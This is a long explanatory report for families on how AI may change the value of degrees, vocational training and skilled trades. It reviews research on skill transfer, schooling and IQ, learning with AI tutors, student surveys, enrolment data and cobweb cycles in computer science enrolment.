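Skills can lose value in a growing occupation too. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how fast employers' requirements changed. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) They describe a career as a race between learning on the job and existing skills becoming obsolete.

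As a hypothetical example, suppose two graduates each learn enough every year to make their work worth 5% more. In a slow-changing occupation, old knowledge loses 1% of its value a year, so the first graduate's work gains about 4% a year and is worth 48% more after ten years. In a fast-changing one, old knowledge loses 4% a year, so the second graduate's work gains about 1% a year and is worth only 10% more after ten years. The second graduate has learned just as much, but much of that learning has replaced outdated knowledge.

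The real figures fit this account. Graduates in applied subjects such as computer science and engineering earned 44% more than non-STEM graduates at age 24, but only 14% more at 35, according to RealClearPolicy's summary of the research, *Running Hard, But Not Keeping Up* (2020). Graduates in mathematics, physics and biology started with only a small advantage. The share of applied-subject graduates working in STEM occupations also fell with age, from 62.5% at 23 or 24 to about 41% at 50.

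These graduates were still ahead at 35, so the figures aren't a reason to avoid studying engineering. But starting salary seems to be a poor guide to a degree's value, and families comparing courses may learn more from earnings ten or fifteen years after graduation. Leaving a technical job isn't always a failure, since some engineers become managers.

The findings also complicate the advice to choose a general education. A computer science degree counts as general in the eleven-country study because it comes from a university, but much of what it teaches can quickly become outdated. Some manual skills may change slowly. How fast the required knowledge changes may matter more to a child than whether the school is called academic or vocational. Silliman and Virtanen similarly doubt that this distinction captures how demand for skills is changing.

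### When the new technology is best at desk work

All these studies describe a period when machines took over mainly routine work in factories and offices. An academic education often led to professional desk jobs that machines could not do. Today's AI is strongest at this kind of work, including writing, programming and analysing documents, so the old pattern might weaken or reverse.

An early sign of change is that young Americans have fared worse since 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, where graduates are concentrated. But experienced workers in the same occupations have done well, and less than four years of data can't show who will be employed at 55.

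Whether general education will keep helping older workers depends largely on why it helped them in the past, if it did. If it helped by giving them access to office jobs, AI could remove most of the benefit. If it helped them learn new tasks more easily, the benefit could grow, since there will be more new tasks to learn. The German survey gives some support to the second explanation, because generally educated men kept working longer than vocationally educated men even within the same group of occupations. This is far from proof, since the comparison could not adjust for ability.

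Silliman and Virtanen's evidence about automation also needs updating. They found that the vocational track did not lead students into jobs at greater risk of automation, but they measured that risk by how routine the work was. Under a measure based on what AI does now, some of the academic students' jobs might look riskier than the vocational students'.

### The case for a skilled trade

Many parents who worry about office work are now considering electrical work, plumbing and similar trades. These trades are only part of vocational education. Among the Swedish vocational students Hall studied, 83% of the men took technical or industrial courses, but 51% of the women took health or social care and 31% took business subjects. A vocational course in bookkeeping prepares students for the kind of desk work that AI does well.

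There is a fairly good case for choosing a skilled trade now. Skilled trades did well in Steele and Cruz's 2026 comparison of pay and exposure to AI. A plumber works in a different building each day, often in a cramped space with badly installed pipes. Robots are poor at working in such varied conditions, and the progress in robotics that Broady and colleagues described in 2026 was mostly in demonstrations.

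A trade also lets young people earn early. The Finnish results suggest that an average student who trains for an occupation at 16 can stay ahead of similar academic students in earnings into their thirties. Early earnings are an advantage when the future is uncertain, because they don't depend on what employers will want decades later.

The case for manual work as a safe choice is weaker for a child born this month, who would finish training in about 2045. Robots could improve for nearly two decades before then, and for another four or five during the child's career. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed in 2025 and 2026 expected rapid progress in AI to reduce the share of Americans in blue-collar work by 2050, but not the share in white-collar work. Blue-collar work includes factory jobs, which are easier to automate than house repairs, so the outlook for plumbers might be better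 than for blue-collar workers as a whole.

AI could lower electricians' pay even if robots don't replace them. Tradespeople are paid partly for knowing what is wrong and how to fix it safely. If a camera and an AI system could guide a less trained person through the repair, customers would still need someone to do the work but might pay less for it. Licensing rules and liability for accidents would slow this down, as they do in other occupations.

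A trade can become overcrowded even if robots never do its work. A trade with 100,000 workers who each stay for forty years needs about 2,500 new people a year to replace those who retire. If worried families send 5,000 a year instead, it will have 125,000 workers after ten years, and each will have a fifth less work if the total amount stays the same. Lower prices might attract more customers, but if office workers were losing their jobs, fewer households could afford a new bathroom.

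Small trades can fill up particularly fast. Solar panel installation is growing quickly but is still small, so a few popular training programmes could supply many of the new workers it needs.

The German results show that physically heavy work doesn't explain the whole difference between the tracks in later life, but they don't show that it is harmless. An electrician who qualifies in 2045 will be 50 in 2076 and may still have fifteen or twenty years to work. If their knees no longer let them crawl under floors, they will need another way to use what they know, such as pricing jobs, inspecting other people's work, teaching apprentices or running a firm.

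All of these require more reading, arithmetic and dealing with people than the original job. For a teenager who wants a trade, a programme that continues mathematics and language classes and leaves higher education open is therefore better than one that teaches only the trade, provided the extra classes don't make them drop out.

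## Experiments on teaching general skills

Parents often hear that they should teach adaptability, critical thinking and creativity rather than prepare a child for a particular occupation. *Tips for parents*, from the American research institute Brookings, introduces a series of tip sheets on ten "core skills" for children aged 10 to 14 who are growing up with AI, beginning with persistence and knowledge.

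Advice to teach children general skills assumes that these skills can be taught, that children will then use them on tasks unlike those in the lessons, and that employers will still pay for them in 2044. Experiments can test the first two assumptions but not the third.

Psychologists use the word *transfer* for the effect of learning one thing on learning or doing another. Learning algebra may make geometry easier, which is *near transfer* because the two subjects have a lot in common. If algebra also made it easier to learn Chinese, that would be *far transfer*. A skill that is supposed to protect a child however jobs change has to transfer far, because nobody can practise the tasks of 2044 yet.

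### Chess, music and memory training

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability, according to *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017). That is 7 or 8 points on an IQ test. The difference may arise because chess makes people cleverer, or because clever people are more likely to take it up and stay with it.

To find out which, Sala and Gobet combined the results of many experiments, a method called *meta-analysis*. In the experiments, children learned chess or music, or trained their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, on other abilities such as mathematics, reading and intelligence.

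| Training | All experiments | Other children did nothing new | Other children did a different new activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

An effect of 0.34 would be worthwhile, since it equals about 5 IQ points, enough to move an average child from 50th to about 37th place in a group of 100. But the benefits of music and memory training almost vanish when the comparison group also gets a new activity. Children who start something exciting may try harder on the final test because they expect to do better, and a comparison group that carries on as usual doesn't get that boost.

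*Your move*, a study of chess and mathematics scores, cites the same 0.34 as a sign that chess skills do transfer to schoolwork. That figure comes from 24 studies of about 5,200 young people, but only one study gave the comparison group another activity, so the rest can't separate the effect of chess from that of doing something new.

Training children's working memory improved their scores on other, similar memory tests by about 0.45 standard deviations, whichever comparison group the researchers used.

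Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, extended the analysis to adults, video games and exercise games, with about 22,000 participants. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12. It fell to 0.00 when they kept only studies with an active comparison group and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

Some researchers object that every training programme is different, so an average could hide one that works. Gobet and Sala reply that if some programmes worked and others didn't, their results would vary more than chance would explain, and they found no sign of that. Another team found that the type of comparison group made no real difference. Gobet and Sala think this team counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer with far transfer. Gobet and Sala's own evidence is strongest for memory training and weakest for chess, where they had only three samples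 with an active comparison group.

Enjoyment is a good reason for a child to play chess, but parents who pay for lessons to prepare a child for an unknown career are probably wasting their money.

### What schooling does to intelligence scores

Unlike brain training, school seems to raise intelligence. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets on more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raised IQ scores by roughly 1 to 5 points.

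The difficulty is that children with high scores tend to stay in education longer anyway. The studies dealt with this in three ways.

| What the studies compared | Average age at the later test | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same earlier test score but different amounts of education | 63 | 1.2 |
| People before and after a law made pupils stay at school longer | 48 | 2.1 |
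| Children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 10 | 5.2 |

The largest estimate, 5.2 points, is the least useful for judging effects on a career. It comes from comparing children who were born a few days apart but differ by a whole year of schooling. This is a good comparison, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this kind that checked whether the advantage lasted into adulthood. The effect was also larger on tests of school subjects (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points), as one would expect if children do best on what they have just learned.

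The studies of new laws are more useful for long-term planning. In the 1960s, for example, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different places, and the men affected scored about 3.7 points higher on the army's test for each extra year of school. Across all these studies, the benefit showed no sign of fading with age, even in people around 70. It applies mainly to pupils who would otherwise have left school as early as they could, so it may be smaller for a child who would have stayed anyway.

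The figure of 1.2 is the least certain. Suppose two ten-year-olds both score 110 on an imperfect test, but their true abilities are 105 and 115. The abler child is more likely to go to university and will probably score higher as an adult, even if university teaches nothing that the test measures. Anyone comparing the two by their childhood scores would wrongly attribute the difference to university. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) corrected for this error, and for a rather coarse adult test, in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*. Using data on British people born in 1970, they estimated the effect of higher education at only 0.4 points a year.

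Nobody has established that the gains add up over many years, so it would be wrong to multiply 2.1 by thirteen years of school and expect 27 points.

### Why both findings can be true

An intelligence score summarizes the results of several tests, such as remembering a story or finding the pattern in a set of shapes. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, which suggests a general ability that psychologists call *g*. School could raise the score by improving *g* or by improving many separate skills.

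In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) tried to determine whether education improves general cognitive ability (*g*) or only specific skills. They used data from 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten tests at about 70. The data best fit a model in which education improved performance on seven of the ten tests directly, without improving *g*. If schooling adds 3 points to each of seven tests and nothing to the other three, the average of all ten rises by 2.1 points, even though the person's general ability hasn't changed.

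This would explain why schooling raises scores but chess doesn't. A school year takes hundreds of hours and covers reading, arithmetic, science and much else, so it produces near transfer to many kinds of task. Memory training is short and covers only one kind. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* adds that knowledge may improve people's strategies for remembering and reasoning, and that school is on average more stimulating than working or being unemployed at the same age.

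The explanation is plausible but not proven. It rests on one group of Scots who weren't randomly assigned to stay at school, and on a childhood test with the kind of error that Eriksson's team corrected for. Most of the studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined used separate tests and didn't measure *g*, so they can't test the explanation.

For a family, the practical result is much the same either way. Years of broad schooling have better evidence behind them than any short course that promises to make a child cleverer. (These studies compare more schooling with less, so they don't show whether an academic track is better than a vocational one.)

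### Why critical thinking depends on the subject

Courses that teach critical thinking have some effect on test scores, though the scores don't capture all of the skill. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) summarises a large meta-analysis from 2015. Teaching raised scores on general tests of critical thinking by 0.30 standard deviations, and on tests in a particular subject by 0.57. Courses that taught only general principles had an effect of 0.26, compared with 0.38 for those that combined them with a subject, though chance could explain the difference.

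So critical thinking can be taught, but it is less clear whether students then use it on other kinds of task. *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (2020), by the psychologist Daniel Willingham in American Educator, points out that evaluations usually test students on the same sort of task they practised. Researchers who tested students on different tasks have found either no benefit or a modest one that soon faded. Learning to program helped somewhat more than learning Latin or chess, with modest benefits for mathematics, reasoning and creative thinking, but none for literacy.

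A well-known experiment shows why transfer is hard. People had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would also damage the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people had just read a story in which rebels capture a fortress in a similar way, by splitting up and attacking from all sides, but they still couldn't solve the medical problem. When the researchers mentioned that the story might help, almost everyone solved it, which shows that they had the right idea but hadn't noticed that it applied.

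People who know a subject well are much better at noticing when a rule applies. Someone who has solved many problems about small samples will recognise the next one, whether it concerns dice or exam results. Their knowledge also helps them carry out the rule. Anyone can learn that the two groups in an experiment should be alike in every relevant way, but they need to know something about memory to decide what is relevant in a memory experiment. Experts lose much of their advantage outside their own field. Neurologists, for example, are poor at diagnosing heart problems.

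This is why Willingham recommends teaching the kinds of thinking each subject needs, such as asking who wrote a historical document and why, and having students practise them for at least three to five years. *Teaching critical thinking* (2021), a review for the New South Wales Department of Education in Australia, also concluded that critical thinking is built on subject knowledge. Students may already learn much of their critical thinking through ordinary study. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), another meta-analysis, found that students' critical thinking improved substantially during a normal college education, and that special efforts to teach it across the whole curriculum did not necessarily add lasting gains.

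Teachers can make students more likely to apply what they learn to new problems. In one experiment, business students read two stories about difficult negotiations, one between international companies and one between friends planning a holiday. Both negotiations ended with the same kind of contract. Two weeks later, students who had to compare the stories were more likely to use that kind of contract to solve a new problem than students who had only read them. A parent could do something similar by asking a child what a new problem has in common with an old one.

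Adaptability is harder to test than critical thinking, because in a proper trial researchers would have to teach it to some children and then wait for their occupations to change. The closest substitute is to measure how quickly someone learns something new, which depends heavily on what they already know. A teenager with a good grasp of mathematics can pick up statistics, accounting or a new kind of engineering faster than one without it. In that sense, a school teaches adaptability whenever it teaches a subject that many others build on.

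### Social skills and persistence

In at least one experiment, teaching children to manage their behaviour and get on with others had impressive long-run results. In the 1980s, researchers in Montreal chose about 250 disruptive boys from kindergartens in poor neighbourhoods and randomly offered some of them a two-year programme when they were about seven. It trained the boys in social skills and self-control, and their parents in handling difficult behaviour. Yann Algan and colleagues reported in 2022 that the boys in the programme went on to commit fewer crimes, get more education and, into their late thirties, earn about 20% more a year than the others.

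This is far better evidence of lasting transfer than anything from brain training, since the researchers measured pay and crime decades after the lessons ended. But the sample was small, and the boys already had serious problems, so a sociable child from a calm home would probably gain much less. The programme also trained parents, so we can't tell how much the lessons alone achieved.

Cheaper programmes have had much smaller effects. Some teach a *growth mindset*, the belief that people can improve their abilities through effort and good methods. David Yeager and colleagues published the largest American trial of this approach in 2019. About 12,000 students aged 14 or 15 took an online course, lasting less than an hour, on either growth mindset or how the brain works. Among students with lower grades, the growth-mindset course raised average grades by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale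 by the end of the school year.

That is a good result for an hour's work, but the change is small and is known to have lasted only as long as the researchers measured it. Results elsewhere are mixed. A trial in about 100 English primary schools found no improvement in test results. A 2023 meta-analysis of 63 studies by Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne found an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which could be zero after correction for publication bias. Supporters answer that the method helps mainly struggling students in supportive schools, so they would expect a low average.

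The best evidence on teamwork is more about how much the skill matters than how to teach it. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) tested people's individual skills, randomly assigned each person to several teams, and predicted how well each team would do. Some people repeatedly made their teams do better than predicted. These "team players" were no more intelligent or educated than the rest, but they scored higher on a standard test of social intelligence. Social skills improved a team's performance about as much as IQ did.

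Each person worked in several randomly chosen teams, so getting good teammates by chance can't easily explain this result. Weidmann and Deming only identified people who already had the skill; they did not try to develop it in others. A child may learn teamwork by working in teams, but the experiment did not test that.

Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012, while jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Social skills also raised pay much more in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s. Deming argues that this is because people with good social skills can divide up work more easily, so everyone on a team does what they are best at.

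Using the same surveys, Kim and Kwon (2024) found in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes* that the growth in pay for social skills was largely confined to workers with a college education. Social skills may be worth more to workers who also have technical knowledge to share.

These figures are about the past, and the reason for the trend could weaken. If an AI system takes over tasks that a team of five used to divide among themselves, there is less to coordinate. But if AI does more of the technical work, what remains may be mostly persuading, reassuring and negotiating with people. Even that work may be automated, since social intelligence is already less of a barrier to automation than Frey and Osborne expected in 2013. The Montreal programme shows that skills taught in the 1980s could still benefit people in the 2010s, but no trial can yet show whether skills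 taught now will do so in the 2040s.

### Learning with AI

A child born this month will probably have AI help with schoolwork from an early age, which could make all these skills easier to learn or easier to avoid learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that the students who could use an ordinary version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse when they later took an exam on their own.

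A third group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better than students without AI on the practice problems, but not detectably better or worse on the exam. The hints therefore seem to have prevented most of the harm.

AI help may also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Some could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems. Then the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do alone and could skip any of them.

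| Final problems, without AI | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. This excluded 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so more weak students remained in the AI group. The second experiment tested people beforehand to fix this, and the gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6. The gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

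How people used the AI seemed to matter, though they chose for themselves how to use it. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. Those who had access to AI but reported not using it solved 89%, well above the 77% for people who never had access, even though both groups had worked alone. The non-users must have differed in some other way, such as motivation, and the same could be true of those who asked for hints.

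The participants were adults who were paid a flat fee and had no reason to care about fractions, and the session took about fifteen minutes. Some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Their safest conclusion is that people who get answers from AI miss the practice they would otherwise have had.

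Other trials have had mixed results. Fan describes one in which undergraduates who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, access to AI raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained after a week. People who had used the AI to explain ideas gained the most. In a trial with 968 people, participants practised responding with empathy while an AI system commented on their attempts, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. This suggests that AI could help teach a social skill if the learner does the talking.

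Fan cites reviews in which only a small minority of studies gave strong evidence about cause and effect. Another review found that only 21% of its 56 studies met the minimum requirements for statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. In the trials Fan describes, people tended to learn more when they used AI for explanations or hints than when it did the work for them, but in many of those trials they chose how to use it.

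Students will be more tempted to let AI do their work as AI improves. Davies (2026), in *Course design in the age of AI*, models a student who cares about marks and effort but not about learning. Suppose this student could earn 80 marks alone on a task that takes only effort. In the model, the effort cancels out half the value of those marks, so the student will hand the task to AI once AI can earn more than 40. Teachers can respond by changing the tasks, but students then learn less than they would have without AI.

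In a version of the model where AI can also make a student's own effort more productive, better AI makes strong students learn faster and weak students learn more slowly. Unlike the student in the model, many real students care about learning, and some have parents who check on them. But if the pattern is right, a child needs a solid base of knowledge to benefit from AI, and will have to build much of it by doing work that AI could have done.

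## How families and students respond to predictions

Parents and students have to act before anyone can check a forecast about the 2040s, and many say AI has already changed their plans. If a forecast scares thousands of students away from a field in the same year, fewer graduates will compete for its jobs four years later, and that alone may make the forecast wrong.

### Saving for college

Prior (2026), in *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings*, reported in November that anxiety about AI was shrinking families' college savings. The one-in-seven figure came from an online survey of 921 parents of schoolchildren, which The Harris Poll ran seven months earlier, in April, for a personal finance company (Intuit Credit Karma, *How AI is reshaping how parents think about their kids’ futures*). In that survey, 15% of parents said they had cut how much they were saving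 for college because they were less certain it would be worth the cost. Given the margin of error, the true share is probably between 12% and 18%.

That is reasonable evidence of what parents say, but Prior reads too much into it. When parents save less each month, their balance still grows, but more slowly, and Credit Karma didn't report how much less they were saving. In the same survey, 34% said they were saving more overall to give their children a financial cushion. Some parents may have done both by moving money from a college fund to ordinary savings.

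Another company, Fidelity, reports in *More Parents Than Ever are Saving for College* (2026) that a record 84% of the 2,081 families it surveyed in May had started saving for college, up from 74% in 2024. But Fidelity surveyed only families who expected their children to go to college, so the sample left out parents who had given up on the idea. Fidelity also manages college savings accounts, so it benefits if people think saving is normal. Neither company published account records, which would be better evidence than either survey.

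In Credit Karma's survey, about 29% of all parents said they were holding off on some financial changes until their child was older and the effects of AI were clearer. Waiting to choose a subject to study does little harm, but waiting to save does more, because money put aside later has less time to grow.

### What students say they have changed

SurveyMonkey (2026) polls Americans about AI and jobs each quarter with CNBC. In August, it reported that AI had led 31% of students, including workers who are also studying, to change the industry they were aiming for or to consider changing it. The summary gives no sample size and doesn't separate students who had changed from those who had only considered it. Among all workers, 10% had changed and 13% had considered it.

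In its May round, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 10% of students had switched field because of AI and 29% were considering it. It also found that 62% thought AI had made college less worthwhile. In August only 33% thought so, and 30% thought AI had made college more worthwhile. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in three months, so a change in the question or the answer options probably explains most of the difference.

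Other surveys give similar figures for switching. Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 students in October 2025, and 16% said they had changed their major (main subject) because of AI (*College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*). The students came from an online panel that people choose to join, so they may not be typical. WTOP (2026) reported on a survey of more than 9,500 people by EAB, a company that advises colleges, which put the share at roughly 10% among students who started in 2025.

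If 16% of all American undergraduates had switched majors, that would be about 2.5 million people. Some would have switched anyway, since about a third of bachelor's students change major within three years, according to the US Department of Education. A student who was already bored with accounting may now give AI as the reason for switching.

Students who switched majors did not all move towards safer work. *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026) reports that, of the students in Gallup's survey who had changed major, 26% went into social sciences, 17% into business and 13% into technology. One student may leave technology because AI can write code, while another may enter it because they expect AI to provide the jobs.

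Students may also be more worried than employers' plans justify. Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (2026) describes a British survey in which employers reported less drastic changes to entry-level jobs than people early in their careers feared. The survey covered 710 early-career people but only 30 employers, which is too few to settle the question.

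### What the enrolment records show

College records are better evidence of behaviour. The National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects enrolment data from nearly all American colleges, found that undergraduate enrolment in computer science at four-year colleges fell by 8.1% in autumn 2025, to about 606,000. Its report *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) implies a fall of about 53,000 students from the year before. This was the largest one-year fall for any major since at least 2020, according to *Fewer students choose computer science* in the Independent on Saturday.

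The decline has since accelerated. The next table combines figures from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) and *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

| Undergraduate enrolment, change from a year earlier | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, four-year colleges | −8.4% | −12.4% |
| Computer science, two-year colleges | −11.2% | −12.3% |
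| Health, four-year colleges | +6% to +7% | +6.2% |
| Health, two-year colleges | +6% to +7% | +4.3% |
| Mainly vocational two-year colleges | +2.8% | not given |
| All undergraduates | +1.3% | +0.6% |

Undergraduate enrollment in computer science at four-year colleges has fallen by about a fifth in two years, if the preliminary figure holds. Of the students who began a bachelor's degree in the field in autumn 2024, 85% were still studying a year later, the lowest share among the ten largest fields, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). The share in engineering was 93.1%.

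Economists at Goldman Sachs tested whether AI explains the pattern. They used census data to find out which jobs graduates of more than 180 majors had taken, then scored each major by how easily AI could automate those jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *College students are voting with their feet on AI* that enrolment in 2025–26 shifted away from the high-risk majors, which had not happened before 2024–25. This is good evidence that students are leaving the subjects most exposed to AI, but it doesn't show whether they are reacting to predictions about AI or to recent graduates' trouble finding work.

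Some of the students have chosen fields close to computer science. Nearly 80,000 were taking degrees in data science or data analytics by autumn 2025, and ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes wide interest in computer science among students who aren't majoring in it.

The move to skilled trades is much smaller than surveys suggest. In SurveyMonkey's May poll, 8% of students said they were switching to a trade job or actively planning to, which would be about 1.5 million people nationally. In spring 2026, mainly vocational two-year colleges gained 24,000 students, after two years of stronger growth, while two-year colleges that mostly prepare students to transfer to a university gained 112,000. College records leave out apprentices who train with an employer, and GZERO Media reports that programmes in welding, construction and mechanical work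 have grown in recent years. Students also need time to carry out their plans. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes people who have already left office work for teaching, health care and the trades, some of whom made sacrifices to do so.

### Fifteen-year-olds' job hopes

Younger teenagers have historically been slow to change their plans. The PISA survey asks fifteen-year-olds what job they expect to have at about 30. In *Dream Jobs?* (2020), the OECD compared answers from 41 countries and found that in 2018, 53% of girls and 47% of boys expected to do one of the ten jobs most popular with their sex, up 4 and 8 percentage points since 2000. Doctor, teacher and business manager were on both lists.

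Teenagers' hopes became slightly narrower between those two surveys, even though the internet became part of ordinary life and smartphones arrived during that time. The OECD's 2025 follow-up, *The State of Global Teenage Career Preparation*, found that expectations had changed little by 2022. About 39% of students could not name a clear expectation, a larger share than before. Almost all the students surveyed answered before ChatGPT's release, so the results can't show how AI has affected teenagers.

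Popular jobs can be good choices, since schools and hospitals employ many people. But far more teenagers expect to become doctors than medical schools can train, and many have probably never met anyone who does the jobs they overlook.

### The cobweb cycle

When students do respond to the job market, they may all respond at once. Economists call one possible result the *cobweb cycle*, because its path on a graph of supply and demand looks like a spider's web. They first used the idea to explain swings in farm prices. In engineering it would work like this:

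1. Demand for engineers jumps, and starting pay rises.
2. School leavers notice the high pay and enrol in engineering.
3. They need about four years to graduate, so the shortage continues in the meantime.
4. They graduate together, and pay falls.
5. The next school leavers see low pay and choose something else, which causes another shortage four years later.

Suppose 10,000 engineers normally graduate each year and start on $70,000. Every extra $1,000 of starting pay attracts 200 more students, and every extra 1,000 graduates lower starting pay by $4,000. Now suppose a one-off jump in demand raises starting pay to $80,000.

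| Year | Graduates | Starting pay | Students who enrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $80,000 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 12,000 | $62,000 | 8,400 |
| 8 | 8,400 | $76,400 | 11,280 |
| 12 | 11,280 | $64,880 | 8,976 |

Students who enrolled when pay was highest graduated into the worst market, and those who enrolled when it was lowest graduated into a good one. Each swing in pay is 80% as large as the one before, because an extra $1,000 in pay attracts 200 more students, who later lower pay by $800. If it attracted 250 more, the swings would never shrink.

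In a 1976 paper, the economist Richard Freeman found a cycle among American engineers. Enrolment followed starting salaries, and large graduating classes then pushed salaries down. The cycle depends on students mistakenly assuming that today's pay will last until they graduate.

Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen challenged that assumption in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004). In their model, students consider what they can expect to earn over a whole career, including how demand is likely to change. They found that enrolment was very sensitive to these prospects, but found no evidence of recurring cobweb gluts and shortages. They attributed engineering's booms and slumps to changes in demand, such as changes in research and development spending.

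If Freeman is right, a student choosing a degree can gain by entering a field that others are leaving, but if Ryoo and Rosen are right, the others may have good reasons to leave.

### Computer science since 2013

American colleges awarded about 51,000 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences in 2012–13, the year before President Obama's call to teach more children to code, and more than 108,000 in 2021–22. Software developers' pay stayed high while the number of graduates doubled. Under a simple cobweb model, pay would have fallen within about four years of the first surge. Students therefore seem to have judged demand correctly for most of this period, as Ryoo and Rosen would expect.

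The last few years look more like Freeman's account. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computing departments, followed 83 of them from 2020 to 2025. In 2025 those departments awarded a record 32,266 computer science degrees, 12.8% more than the year before, while the number of new majors fell by 12.9%, according to CRA's *Bachelor's Programs*. Most of these graduates had enrolled about four years earlier, during the boom after the pandemic.

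Junior hiring began to fall in 2022, but the number of new computer science majors kept rising until 2024. Many students seem to have reacted only after they saw older students struggling to find work. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends*, Princeton computer scientist Rusinkiewicz said that much of the earlier growth had come from the belief that a tech job was nearly guaranteed.

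Even students who looked ahead carefully in 2020 could not have foreseen ChatGPT. If AI has permanently reduced the demand for beginners, the students now avoiding computer science are making a sensible choice rather than repeating the mistake Freeman described. It should be easier to tell which is happening around 2030, when this year's smaller intake graduates. If starting pay in computer science then rises faster than in other fields, too many students probably stayed away.

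An earlier slump gives some support to the cobweb view. After the dot-com crash, the number of computer science degrees fell from about 59,500 in 2003–04 to about 38,000 in 2008–09. Someone who enrolled in 2006, when the subject was out of fashion, graduated just before a decade of strong demand. The same could happen on a small scale at Carleton College in Minnesota, which has 73 computer science majors among its seniors and 34 among its juniors (MarketWatch, 2026). The juniors will compete with about half as many classmates, but also with AI and graduates of other colleges.

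Today's enrolment figures are nearly useless for planning the education of a child born this month. With a four-year degree, one full cobweb cycle, in which a field becomes crowded and then unpopular, takes about eight years, so computer science could go through two more cycles before 2044.

### What the experts advise

Advice to families often sounds like common sense, but it usually depends on an assumption about the 2040s that the adviser doesn't state.

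Prior writes that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, answered "Probably not" when a mother asked whether to save for college for her children, aged four and five. They would start college around 2040, so his answer depends on the assumption that a degree will no longer be worth its price within about fourteen years. Shaan Patel, who founded the test-preparation company Prep Expert, argues that cutting college savings removes a child's choices before the child can make any. Patel's company benefits when teenagers apply to college, but his argument depends only on money still being useful.

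The economist Daniel Susskind advises children to learn to work both with AI and without it. People who can't use AI may be unable to compete with those who can, and people who can't work without it may be unable to tell when it is wrong. The advice has the considerable advantage that nobody has to guess which occupations will survive, though it assumes that employers in the 2040s will still want people who combine their own knowledge with a machine's. Learning to work without AI has some experimental support, since the high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later did worse on their own. The advice to learn to work with AI is harder to follow eighteen years ahead, because a child who masters today's tools will have to learn different ones by 2044.

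Another common suggestion is to choose a field rather than a job title. Jaime Casap, who was Google's chief education evangelist, used to tell children to think about what problem they wanted to solve instead of what they wanted to be, because that question leads them to ask what they need to learn. Someone interested in preventing disease, for instance, could become a nurse, a statistician or something that has no name yet. This assumes that fields outlast job titles, as they usually have. But a whole field can shrink too, even one that seemed safely broad, as "computers" would have in 2013.

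Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has recommended plumbing because he expects machines to take a long time to match people at physical work. Steele and Cruz's ranking of occupations by pay and exposure to AI, which puts health care at the top, leads to similar advice. For a 17-year-old, this advice depends only on robots improving slowly for some years, but for a newborn it depends on machines still being poor at this work in the 2060s.

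Like a trade, health care could become overcrowded, since enrolment has grown for three years in a row. Lichtenberg notes that nursing programmes have limited places, which would protect nurses from a glut but means some students who take the advice won't get in.

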